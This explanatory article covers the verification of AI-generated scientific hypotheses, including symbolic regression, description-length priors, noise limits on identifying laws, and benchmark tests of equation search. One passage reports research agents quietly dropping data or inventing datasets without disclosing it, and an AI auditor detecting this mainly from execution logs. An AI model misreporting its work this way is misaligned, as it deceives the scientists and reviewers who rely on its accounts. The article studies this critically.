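# Overseeing AI-generated scientific hypotheses that humans cannot easily check

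## How AI systems propose hypotheses and why checking them is hard

A scientific hypothesis is a claim about nature that could turn out to be false, such as that a certain law governs the planets, that a certain crystal can exist, or that a drug slows a disease. Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces many such claims, faster than laboratories, clinics and reviewers can test them. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a bottleneck, where the difficult task is distinguishing formulas with scientific meaning from those that only fit the data. Overseeing AI-generated hypotheses means finding ways to make that distinction for formulas and all other kinds of proposals when nobody can examine each one directly.

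### Three kinds of proposer

The oldest kind of hypothesis-generating program searches for equations. Ordinary regression starts from a formula a person has chosen, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well, combining variables and constants through operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms. An early example, BACON, looked for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant across a table of measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits it with rediscovering the forms of well-known laws. Many current programs imitate evolution by generating a population of formulas, keeping those that fit the data best, recombining them and penalising length.

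Planetary motion is a standard exercise for programs that look for physical laws in data. Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) built a program that goes from that law to Newton's law of gravitation by joining smaller formulas, each with its own physical meaning. They built it this way because searches that go from data to final formula in one step often return long expressions with no physical meaning. Newton's law was already known, so the exercise checks the method and adds nothing to physics.

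A predictive model learns from examples to map inputs to outputs, and people can use it to generate hypotheses by running it on inputs that nobody has tried. GNoME, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned from known crystals to predict whether a new arrangement of atoms would be stable or would decompose into compounds of lower energy. The system generated candidates by altering known crystals and by starting from chemical formulas. Researchers checked the candidates with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation and used the results for further training. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, and rated 380,000 of them most stable. Outside laboratories had independently made 736, about one in 3,000 of the full list. Chemists already had the means and some reason to make those crystals, so they are a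 poor guide to the rest.

AI agents are the newest kind. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that is given a goal and tools, then plans and carries out many steps by itself. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) started from the name of an eye disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and ranked them along with laboratory tests for each. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and listed 30 existing drugs that might act on the top-ranked mechanism, the weakened ability of certain retinal cells to clear away debris. Researchers tested five of the drugs, Robin analysed the measurements, and in a second round it proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) works on a larger scale. A single run lasts up to 12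 hours and on average reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code.

### One spring and the vocabulary of testing

A small dataset shows how a hypothesis can fit well and still be wrong. Suppose a student hangs weights on a spring that stretches 2 centimetres for every 100 grams. The measurements are imprecise, so the first four readings are 2.1, 3.8, 6.2 and 7.9 centimetres instead of 2, 4, 6 and 8. These deviations are noise, which is variation in the measurements that the law relating weight to stretch does not explain.

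The student tries two formulas. A straight line through zero has one adjustable constant, whose best value is 2.0. A cubic polynomial has four constants, enough to pass exactly through all four readings. But the student has kept back two more readings, at 500 and 600 grams.

| Weight (grams) | Measured stretch (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Cubic (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
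| 300 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 500 (kept back) | 10.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 600 (kept back) | 11.8 | 12.0 | 3.6 |

On the new readings, the line is off by a millimetre or two, as before. The cubic is off by 2.6 centimetres on the first and 8.2 on the second, and it implies that the spring shortens under a heavier load. The cubic overfits, meaning that its extra constants matched the noise in one dataset and made it less accurate on new data. The two new readings are held-out data, which are withheld from a system while it forms a hypothesis and then used to test that hypothesis.

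A spurious fit is a good match between data and a false hypothesis, and held-out data do not catch every one. The straight line passed at 600 grams, but it would fail at five kilograms if that weight permanently deformed the spring, as it might. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, report the same concern from a Royal Society meeting on equation search: a formula that does well between the data points may behave absurdly beyond them.

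A parsimony prior, a rule that gives simpler hypotheses more credence before the data are seen, would have favoured the line even without the extra readings. One exact version of this rule prefers the model with the smallest description length, which is the length of the shortest message that states both the model and the data given that model. Four readings to the nearest millimetre on a ten-centimetre scale take about 27 bits (binary digits) to list. The line takes about 16 bits, with about 7 for its slope and 9 for four small corrections. The cubic needs four constants precise enough to reproduce the four readings, so it saves nothing over the plain list.

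Infinitely many curves pass through any four points. When the data allow several explanations, a learning system prefers some over others because of its assumptions, which are called its inductive bias. In symbolic regression, a person sets much of this bias by choosing the permitted operations and the penalty for longer formulas. Language models offer less control, as Cornelio and colleagues note, and rewording the request can change the answer.

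Chance can also produce a pattern where there is no law. Suppose the student announces a relationship whenever four readings rise in step with some other quantity. Four readings can be shuffled into 24 orders, and only one of them rises throughout, so chance alone would produce the pattern 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time. This is the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it reports an effect when there is none. The shuffled readings are a null model, a simulation or shuffled dataset that shows what results chance alone would give. If a program tried 24 unrelated quantities, such as room temperature and share prices, on average one would pass the test.

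Preregistration guards against this. The student records the hypothesis and the analysis plan before anyone can see the results, so readers know that the reported test was not picked from 24 for its lucky result. A reported result can later be checked by reproduction, which means obtaining it again from the same data, or by replication, which means testing the claim with new data or a new experiment. The cubic would fail the first replication, however many times it had been reproduced.

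### Five obstacles and their remedies

Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review do not grow as fast as the number of AI-generated ideas. Several obstacles cause this gap, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The most visible difficulty is the number of hypotheses. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines a search for a heat-resistant or otherwise hardy material in which agents generate 10,000 compositions, simulations cut them to 40, a programme picks six to synthesise, and two fit the instrument schedule. The outcome depends almost entirely on these cuts, so a search this large needs an explicit selection rule and evidence that the rule works. DeBardeleben warns that if candidates are ranked one by one, all the winners may rest on the same mistaken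 assumption, and he would reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn it. Testing a random sample of the rejects would also help, since otherwise nobody learns what the rule throws away. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that agents spend their effort trying to refute hypotheses instead of adding publishable ones.

Slow or expensive experiments are a separate problem, because they would delay science even if there were only a few proposals. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, call large-scale experimental validation of their agent's ideas infeasible. For one blood cancer, they gave oncologists 30 top-ranked drug ideas, tested five in cells, and found three active. The remedy is more laboratory capacity and a better choice of experiments. Automation provides part of that capacity,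 mainly where samples and procedures are standard, but Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that robots cannot speed up a cell line or a chemical reaction. Experiments also do not always settle the question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical verification as slow, partial, and itself in need of interpretation. Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because computers can check proofs.

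Checking is also hard when a reviewer cannot see how a system reached its conclusion, and more laboratory time does not solve that problem. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied two agents that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The agents sometimes dropped part of the data or invented datasets, and their papers did not mention it. An AI auditor that read only the papers classified them as flawed or sound with 53.7% accuracy, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%. With the full execution records, it reached 81.5%. Developers often do not release such records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. Even complete records are not always enough.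 A chemist could not learn from a full log of GNoME's arithmetic why a crystal should hold together, so the only way to check such a network is to test its outputs.

Sometimes the records are open but very few people can judge them. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads of Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole output, and catching it may take a scientist with deep expertise. In Robin's work on ripasudil, the agent's analysis found that the drug increased the cells' uptake of debris-like beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts of such data must decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that these choices vary between scientists and can affect conclusions. A reader without experience of the assay cannot tell which figure to accept. Because experts are scarce, they should be spared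 routine checks and given a short account of what the system concluded and which evidence is unresolved. New experts also need to be trained, which may get harder if agents take over the routine work through which junior scientists acquire judgement.

Last, some claims cannot be verified this year, however much anyone spends. Gottweis and colleagues caution that strong results in cells do not guarantee an effect in a living body or success in a clinical trial. Errors can also take years to correct. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams announced that he had confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light. His measurements and assumptions were both flawed, and according to Cornelio and colleagues, decades passed before later experiments corrected the error. Claims that cannot yet be verified need a dated record of what was claimed and what would count against it, a provisional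 label in the meantime, and money for the follow-up.

### How many positive results are true

Suppose selection has worked, the experiments are affordable, and 1,000 hypotheses go through a reasonably good test. Assume that one in 100 is true, and that the test detects 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones.

Of the 10 true hypotheses, 8 pass. Of the 990 false ones, 5% pass, which is 49.5, or about 50. So about 58 hypotheses come out positive and 8 of them are true:

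0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

Only about 14% of the positives are true, even though just 5% of false hypotheses test positive. This is because the base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, is low.

A more sensitive test would help little. Even if it caught all 10 true hypotheses, the share of positives that are true would rise only to about 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 62%. Putting the 58 hypotheses that passed through another test of the same quality would instead raise it to 72%, because about 6 true and 2 or 3 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two tests err independently. Two AI reviewers that learned from the same texts may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

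Making hypotheses easier to generate has the opposite effect. If a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses and still only 10 are true, the original test passes the same 8 true ones along with about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the positives are true.

For most AI systems, nobody knows how often the hypotheses they propose are correct. Co-Scientist's three successes out of five don't tell us this rate, because oncologists had picked the five from a list the system had already ranked, and because success meant activity in cells.

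### True, new, important, understood

Cornelio and colleagues observe that in drug and materials research, "discovery" often means proposing a candidate before anyone has verified it.

A hypothesis can easily be true without being new, because novelty depends on what people already knew. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. The genetic elements that carry it take tails from viruses, which lets them enter new species. In 2024, before the team had published, Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. The team's experiments supported the explanation, which was new to the published literature but already known in Penadés's laboratory.

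Importance is partly a matter of values. A crystal on GNoME's list may be real but of no use to anyone. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rate Co-Scientist's output separately for novelty (whether anyone had published the idea) and impact (whether it addressed an important open question). They describe the ratings as subjective assessments, not ground truth, and a hypothesis can score high on both scales and still be false.

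People can also know that something holds without knowing why. Kepler's third law was true, new and important when he published it in 1619, but nobody could explain it until Newton derived it from gravitation in 1687. The explanation was useful because it showed where the law needed correcting. The planets also pull on the Sun and on one another, so Kepler's proportion is very slightly off. If an equation-search program returned Kepler's formula today with an excellent fit, someone would still have to work out why it holds and where it needs correcting.

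## Theory: when noisy data can identify a law, and what simplicity adds

The student with the spring compared two formulas, using readings accurate to a few millimetres. An equation-search program may compare millions of formulas, often using data with noise as large as the effect. Whether the true law can rank first depends on how many data points there are, how noisy they are, and how plausible the law was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, puts all three on one scale.

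### From Bayes' rule to description length

For a formula m and a dataset D, Bayes' rule states:

p(m | D) = p(D | m) · p(m) / p(D)

The left side is the probability that m is the true law, given the data. On the right, p(m) is the probability given to m before anyone saw the data, and p(D | m) is the probability of getting these data if m is true. The last term, p(D), is the same for every formula, so it does not affect how the formulas rank.

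Taking the negative logarithm of what remains turns the product into a sum, and the most probable formula becomes the one with the smallest total:

H(m) = −ln p(D | m) − ln p(m)

This total is the description length, which was shorter for the straight line in the spring example. An efficient code uses short messages for probable things and long messages for improbable ones, so something with probability p takes −ln p nats to state, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The first term is the length of the data's description once the formula is known, and the second is the length of the formula's own description. A formula with a total 1 nat shorter than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a gap of 10 nats means odds of about 22,000 to one.

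A formula such as "stretch equals a times weight" gives the data a definite probability only once a has a value, so the term p(D | m) averages over all the values the constants might take. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, point out that this average automatically penalises extra constants. A formula with many constants may fit very well at one combination of values, but it fits badly at most others, and these bad fits lower the average.

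The average rarely has an exact solution. The usual approximation assumes that the fit is much better near the best values of the constants than elsewhere, and it replaces −ln p(D | m) with B(m)/2. Here B is the Bayesian information criterion:

B(m) = −2 ln L + (k + 1) ln N

L is the probability of the data when the constants have their best values, k is the number of constants, and N is the number of data points. The added 1 is for the noise level, which the program also has to estimate. The description length is then:

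H(m) = B(m)/2 − ln p(m) = −ln L + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p(m)

The first part, −ln L, measures misfit. If the noise follows a bell curve, halving the typical error reduces this part by about 0.7 nats per data point. The middle part is the penalty for the constants. The precision of a fitted constant improves with the square root of N, and stating a constant to that precision takes half of ln N, or 2.3 nats for 100 points. The last part, −ln p(m), is the penalty for the formula's structure, where p(m) is the parsimony prior.

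Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, object that the approximation ignores how wide a range of values each constant could have had. A wider range lowers the average by different amounts for formulas with different numbers of constants, so it can change which formula ranks first.

### The noise level at which a law is lost

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when the true law has the shortest description. They generated between 25 and 400 noisy data points from each of several laws relating one quantity to two others. They then ran a program called the Bayesian machine scientist, which samples formulas in proportion to their probability. They counted a law as unlearnable from a dataset if any sampled formula had a shorter description than the law.

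For one law and 100 data points, the true formula always had the shortest description when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6. Above that level, another formula had a shorter description in some datasets, and above 2, this happened in nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the sampled formulas were trivial, such as a constant.

The team also tested how well the top-ranked formula predicted new data. At low noise, its errors were as small as the noise allowed because it was the true law. The same was true of its errors at high noise, even though the formula was wrong, because the noise swamped the differences between formulas. A formula can therefore be the wrong law even when no other formula would predict better. Predictions were worse than they needed to be only at intermediate noise levels, near the point where the law stops being learnable.

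The threshold can be estimated by comparing the true law with a constant. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and V the variance of the true law, meaning how much its value varies over the range that the data cover. The constant is cheap to state, but it leaves the law's variation unexplained, so its mean squared error is s² + V instead of s². The two descriptions are equally long when

(N/2) ln(1 + V/s²) = ((k − 1)/2) ln N + ln(p_trivial/p_true)

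The left side is what the true law saves by fitting better. The right side is what it costs in extra constants and extra structure. Solving for s gives the threshold:

s = √( V / [ (p_trivial/p_true)^(2/N) · N^((k−1)/N) − 1 ] )

Suppose V is 1, the law has three constants, and its structure takes 10 more nats to encode than the constant model's. The threshold is then about 1.72 with 100 data points and about 3.47 with 400. The table shows the balance on either side of the threshold.

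| Data points | Noise (s) | Saved by better fit (nats) | Extra cost of the law (nats) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 34.7 | 14.6 | True law, by 20.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 11.2 | 14.6 | Constant, by 3.4 |
| 400 | 2 | 44.6 | 16.0 | True law, by 28.6 |
| 400 | 4 | 12.1 | 16.0 | Constant, by 3.9 |

Four times as much data roughly doubles the noise the search can tolerate. With enough data, the search can tolerate any finite amount of noise, provided that the law is among the formulas it considers.

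A reviewer can use these numbers as a quick check. At the threshold, the law accounts for about 25% of the variance in the measurements with 100 points, and about 8% with 400. If a program reports a three-constant formula with this prior probability that explains 15% of the variance in 100 points, the data alone cannot have singled it out, since a constant would have had a shorter description. Passing the check does not show that the data identified the formula, because the threshold is only an upper bound on the noise, and a third formula may have a shorter description than the true law at a lower noise level. The threshold also depends on the variance, constants and prior probability of the unknown law, so *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

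Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that no method can identify the law when noise is above the threshold. This holds for methods that have only the data and the prior. A program that always proposes the same formula will sometimes be right by luck, and a physicist who knows a relevant theory can use it along with the data. In the equation, such knowledge reduces the gap in log prior probability. If theory cuts the gap from 10 nats to 2, the noise threshold for 100 points rises from 1.72 to 2.66. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a proposed law has support from outside the dataset, especially when the data are noisy.

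The range of the data matters as much as their precision. Guimerà and colleagues simulated two quantities over 2,000 time steps, with the first influencing the second. At the lowest noise level, the first quantity barely changed, and the program found only an approximation that worked within that narrow range. With ten times more noise, the quantity varied enough for the program to recover the exact formula. At 100 times the original noise, the program could not recover the formula, but the researchers could still tell which quantity influenced which by counting how often each appeared in the sampled formulas. Data too noisy to support an equation may still support the weaker claim that one quantity depends on another.

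All of this assumes that the law is a formula built from the permitted operations and that the noise is random and unbiased. No comparable calculation exists for a proposed disease mechanism, because nobody can list the alternatives and give each a prior probability.

### Many formulas for the same data

Near the threshold, the true law and the constant have about equally long descriptions, because the true law's better fit offsets the extra length needed to state it. Many other formulas lie between the two in both length and fit. When data are plentiful and clean, misfit dominates the total, and these intermediate formulas have much longer descriptions than the true law. Near the threshold, a better fit saves only a few nats, about as much as an extra constant or operation adds, so quite different formulas end up with similar totals. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that in this region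 another formula often had a shorter description than both the true law and the constant.

Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. Well below the threshold, the formulas in the set resemble the true law and one another, so it hardly matters which one a program returns. Close to the threshold they differ, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo consider this normal for real data.

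For example, Bartlett and colleagues ranked formulas for the square of the universe's expansion rate on data from 1,590 supernovae. The four best were a·x^x, a^(x^b), a·b^(−x) and a·x^(x^b), where x is the factor by which the universe has stretched since a supernova's light left it, and a and b are adjustable constants. The scores of the first and fourth formulas differed by less than 1 nat, so the first was at most 2.5 times as probable as the fourth.

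None of the four is the accepted law. Standard cosmology uses the Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity and in its simplest form is a + b·x³. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports that 36 formulas had shorter descriptions than this equation on the supernova data. On a second dataset, which contains 32 expansion rates inferred from the ages of galaxies, 38 formulas had shorter descriptions than the equation. The best of them was shorter by 7.12 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 1,240 to one in its favor.

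Desmond considers it premature to rule out the Friedmann equation, even though those odds look like strong evidence against it. Over the range of the data, the leading formulas and the Friedmann equation give nearly the same values, so they fit about equally well and the shorter formula ranks higher. The same happened in the second row of the table above, where the constant beat the true law by 3.4 nats, or odds of about 31 to one. With weak data, a parsimony prior will often rank a true law below a false but shorter formula. That ranking is reasonable given the prior, but it does not refute the law.

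To find out whether a law's low rank is evidence against it, researchers can simulate data from that law and run the same search on them. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, did this for Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), a disputed theory that explains the rotation of galaxies by changing the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations instead of adding dark matter. They evaluated about 22 million formulas on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies, and few of the best ones behaved as MOND requires at low accelerations. They then generated artificial data from MOND, with the same range and uncertainties, and found that the search would not be expected to recover MOND from those data either. Without this test, the ranking might have been mistaken for evidence against MOND. They concluded that the galaxy data can neither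 establish nor rule out such a law.

When several formulas remain plausible, a program should report all of them, because a reviewer who sees only its first choice cannot know that the others exist. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) describes a neural network that infers a model's structure from data. As the number of possible components grew, many structures became nearly indistinguishable and the network's first choice was often wrong, but the true structure was usually still among a small set of plausible candidates.

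### Is a simpler formula more likely to be true?

The discussion so far has relied heavily on the parsimony prior, which needs a justification. In *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1998) grants that simple theories are attractive and convenient, but he finds it puzzling how simplicity can be a guide to truth.

Some formulas must be given more probability than others, because there are infinitely many possible formulas and their probabilities must add up to 1. Even on a finite list, giving every formula equal probability favours complexity, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with length and long ones would get most of the probability. But the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 implies only that they must eventually shrink as formulas get longer. It does not determine how fast, or which of two fairly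 short formulas should get more.

The main objection is that a formula's length depends on the language it is written in. Desmond's code gives a formula with k symbols, n of them different, a length of k ln n nats. If the program's operations include tangent, tan(x) has two symbols and a length of 1.4 nats. If they include only sine, cosine and division, the same function becomes sin(x)/cos(x), which has five symbols, four of them different, and a length of 6.9 nats. Its predictions are the same in both languages, but its prior probability is 256 times lower in the second.

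A short formula also does not always correspond to a simple theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony about the kinds of things the theory says exist. Description length measures something like elegance. Desmond also searched for the formula governing inflation, the very rapid expansion thought to have occurred just after the Big Bang, for which there are effectively only three measured numbers to fit. The top-ranked formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field that drives the expansion. It has a short description because it keeps reusing one operation, but Desmond doubts that any sensible theory of particle physics would produce it.

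One reply is to learn the prior from formulas that scientists already use. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), the Bayesian machine scientist does this by counting how often each operation occurs in 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia. Counting alone cannot distinguish sin(x) + sin(y), which is common in physics, from sin(sin(x + y)), which is rare. Bartlett and colleagues therefore trained a small language model on 161 scientific equations to learn which operations tend to occur inside which others. With this prior, the x^x formulas dropped out of the top four for the supernova data, and the Friedmann equation, which was not in the training set, rose to fourth place, 1.72 nats behind the leader.

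This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but the prior now depends on the choice of examples. Bartlett and colleagues found that their prior favoured dividing by a constant over multiplying by a constant, and they note that a different collection could reverse this. A collection of known formulas also contains only the laws that people have found, in the notation they used, so the prior puts unfamiliar kinds of law at a disadvantage. For inflation, Desmond trained the prior on nearly all the formulas that theorists have proposed. The formulas that then ranked highest looked more reasonable, but most of the training examples are rival conjectures about the same event and cannot all be right. Such a prior measures how closely a formula resembles those that theorists have written, and this resemblance is evidence of truth only in fields where their past formulas have held up.

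A more ambitious reply is to look for a measure of simplicity that does not depend on language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. An interpreter written in one general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another, so switching languages changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the interpreter, however complex the object is.

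The fixed amount can be large, however. An interpreter of only 100 bits can shift the odds between two formulas by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30, whereas the 10 nats of structure in the worked example come to about 14 bits. More data would eventually outweigh this difference, because misfit grows with the number of data points while the prior penalty stays the same. But this long-run agreement is no argument for simplicity, because a prior that favours long formulas would also reach it, as long as it gives the true law some probability.

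Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on the same idea in the 1960s. His method gives each possible continuation of the data a probability based on how often a general-purpose computer would print it if coin flips supplied the program, so continuations with short programs get more weight. He later proved that the method's predictions converge on the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. Some authors have taken this result as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

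In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) argues that the proof is circular. Solomonoff's method is equivalent to a Bayesian average over all computable processes, and any such average converges on the truth if it includes the true process. So the proof assumes that a computable process generates the data and concludes that the method works in that case. The preference for short programs adds nothing to the justification. Sterkenburg does not extend this criticism to description length as statisticians use it, which was only inspired by Solomonoff's work. Solomonoff's method is also impossible to run. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) generalises an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed that for any computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which its predictions are always wrong.

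The most practical reply is that simple formulas do better on new data. Sterkenburg suggests looking for a justification in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when success on a sample carries over to new cases. To see how one might work, suppose a bad formula mispredicts 10% of readings. It has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting 100 independent readings right. If a program tries 1,000 formulas, the chance that any bad one gets a perfect score is at most 2.7%. If it tries a million, as many as 27 bad ones could be expected to get one. There are far fewer short formulas than long ones, so a perfect score is better evidence for a formula when the program has searched only short ones.

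But the assurance comes from the small number of formulas, not their shortness. A list of 1,000 long formulas, fixed before anyone saw the data, would give the same guarantee. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds a reason to expect simple formulas to predict well: noise creates large sets of nearly equivalent models, and these tend to include simple ones. That is a good reason to use a simple model for prediction, but it does not show that the model is true.

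A false formula can predict better than the true law, even on plenty of new data. Guimerà and colleagues simulated an ecosystem in which sunlight warms the air, and air temperature affects plant growth and respiration. The formula for air temperature with the shortest description left out sunlight and used growth and respiration instead. It predicted temperature in fresh data from the same simulation better than the true law did, because these effects of temperature carried information about random fluctuations that could not be predicted from the true law. A statistical test of the formula's remaining errors did show that something was missing. An experiment would also show this, because clearing the plants would change the formula's prediction but not the simulated air temperature.

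The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* takes the view, following Sober, that where the razor is plausible, its justification usually depends on empirical assumptions. If so, a parsimony prior is a claim about what the laws in a field tend to look like, and researchers should state it and vary it. In the supernova case, changing the prior while keeping the same data changed the top-ranked formula from a·x^x to one equivalent to (2x² + 1)/a. When the top formula depends this much on the prior, the most useful next measurement is one for which the surviving formulas make different predictions. For the expansion of the universe, that means more precise data or data from further back in time.

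## Controlled tests: can equation search recover known laws?

On the supernova data, a·x^x outranks the Friedmann equation, and nobody can tell whether that is because the Friedmann equation is wrong or because the data are weak. Researchers can remove that doubt by testing whether a program can recover a known law from data. Any other formula that fits well is then a spurious fit, and they can study how the program came to accept it.

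### Choosing among formulas that all fit

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested only the final choice among candidate formulas, not the search that produces them. They computed 100 data points from each of seven common test formulas and added noise with a standard deviation one tenth that of the formula's values. They then made alternative formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and fitting the constants to the noisy data. They continued until they had 100 alternatives that fit those data better than the true formula did, so every one of them had matched some of the noise.

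The test checked whether a selection criterion would still rank the true formula near the top. Each of the main criteria adds a different complexity penalty to the misfit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 1 nat for each constant, and a corrected version adds slightly more when there are few data points. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds 2.3 nats for each constant at this sample size, and minimum description length (MDL) also adds a penalty for every symbol.

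These differences matter because even a useless constant improves the fit a little by chance. The improvement exceeds 1 nat about 16% of the time, so selecting by AIC would keep roughly one useless constant in six. It exceeds 2.3 nats only about 3% of the time. But neither AIC nor BIC penalises a change that adds no constants, such as adding sin(x) to a formula. Under MDL, if the formula has eight distinct symbols, the three extra symbols (plus, sine and x) add a penalty of 3 × ln 8, or about 6.2 nats.

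| Criterion | What it penalises | Mean rank of the true formula | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error alone | Nothing | 61.7 | 21, 91 |
| Bootstrap error estimate | Sensitivity to fresh noise | 31.7 | 7, 74 |
| AIC | Constants | 8.9 | 4, 15 |
| Corrected AIC | Constants, more so with few data | 7.4 | 4, 12 |
| BIC | Constants, more so with many data | 6.0 | 2, 11 |
| MDL | Constants and symbols | 5.1 | 2, 8 |

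No criterion ranked the true formula first in any of the seven cases. Training error alone should have ranked it last, since every rival fit better. Refitting the true formula's constants to the noisy data would explain why it did not rank last, although Soltani and colleagues do not discuss this. The noise was far below the level at which a constant would have had a shorter description than the law, so a law can be easily recoverable by that standard and still rank below a similar formula.

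MDL has the best average, but BIC ranked the truth higher on four of the seven formulas. BIC's average was worse because of two others. It ranked the truth 10th for a peak in two variables and 11th for a ratio of polynomials, while MDL ranked it 2nd and 6th. MDL's top choices also had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data for every formula except the ratio of polynomials, where they were too simple to follow the true curve. The bootstrap estimate, which refits each formula to artificially re-noised data, often picked good predictors but ranked the truth as low as 74th, behind formulas that predicted about as well.

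The first eight formulas on each MDL list always included the true one, which is a good reason to report a shortlist. However, the conditions were favourable, because the true formula was always among the candidates and every criterion that needed the noise level, except the bootstrap, was given the correct value. An earlier comparison on 20 real-world datasets, which Soltani and colleagues discuss, found no reliable criterion. Those that favoured accuracy often overfitted, and those that favoured simplicity underfitted.

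In a full search, the program must generate the true equation before it can select it. Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, tested this at NASA on 12 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with 500 data points each and noise equal to 10% of a typical value. Standard evolutionary searches overfitted almost every dataset, while a program that samples formulas in proportion to their probability overfitted five. Bomarito and Leser then compared three ways of choosing one formula from the program's final sample of 2,000. Choosing the most frequent formula recovered the true equation more reliably than choosing the one that scored best on the training data or on a separate validation set.

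### Accepted laws and real scatter

In the doctoral thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia (2025) ran 25 equation-search programs 30 times each on 12 datasets from physics and astronomy, some of them real measurements. Only one program recovered an accepted law, and it did so on only one dataset. The law was Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period.

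The other results often fit the data very closely. On seven datasets, programs found formulas of 29 symbols or fewer with an R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 1.00 to two decimals. For Kepler's third law, the closest result was 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the planet's distance from the Sun. The tanh function levels off, so this formula implies that a planet's year cannot exceed a certain length, however far out it orbits. Kepler's law has no such limit, but the difference does not show within the range of the data.

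Two of the datasets describe galaxies. Hubble's law states that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, and the Tully-Fisher relation links a spiral galaxy's brightness to its rotation speed. Real galaxies scatter around both, so even the accepted laws have an R² below 1. Some programs found longer formulas with a higher R², but Aldeia concludes that this improvement often came from fitting the scatter. The result closest to Hubble's law was D + 0.090, where D is distance. The small offset implies that a galaxy at zero distance would still be receding.

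Running 25 programs 30 times each produced 750 results per dataset, enough for a few to match even the noise in held-out data by luck. Keeping a final set of data unused until a result has been chosen would avoid this.

Aldeia also included Bode's law, an old rule for the spacing of the planets that has no accepted theory behind it. Programs found formulas that fit better than the rule, but nobody can tell whether they are correct because there is no known answer to check them against. Anyone who uses such a program for research has the same problem.

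### Good orbits, wrong forces

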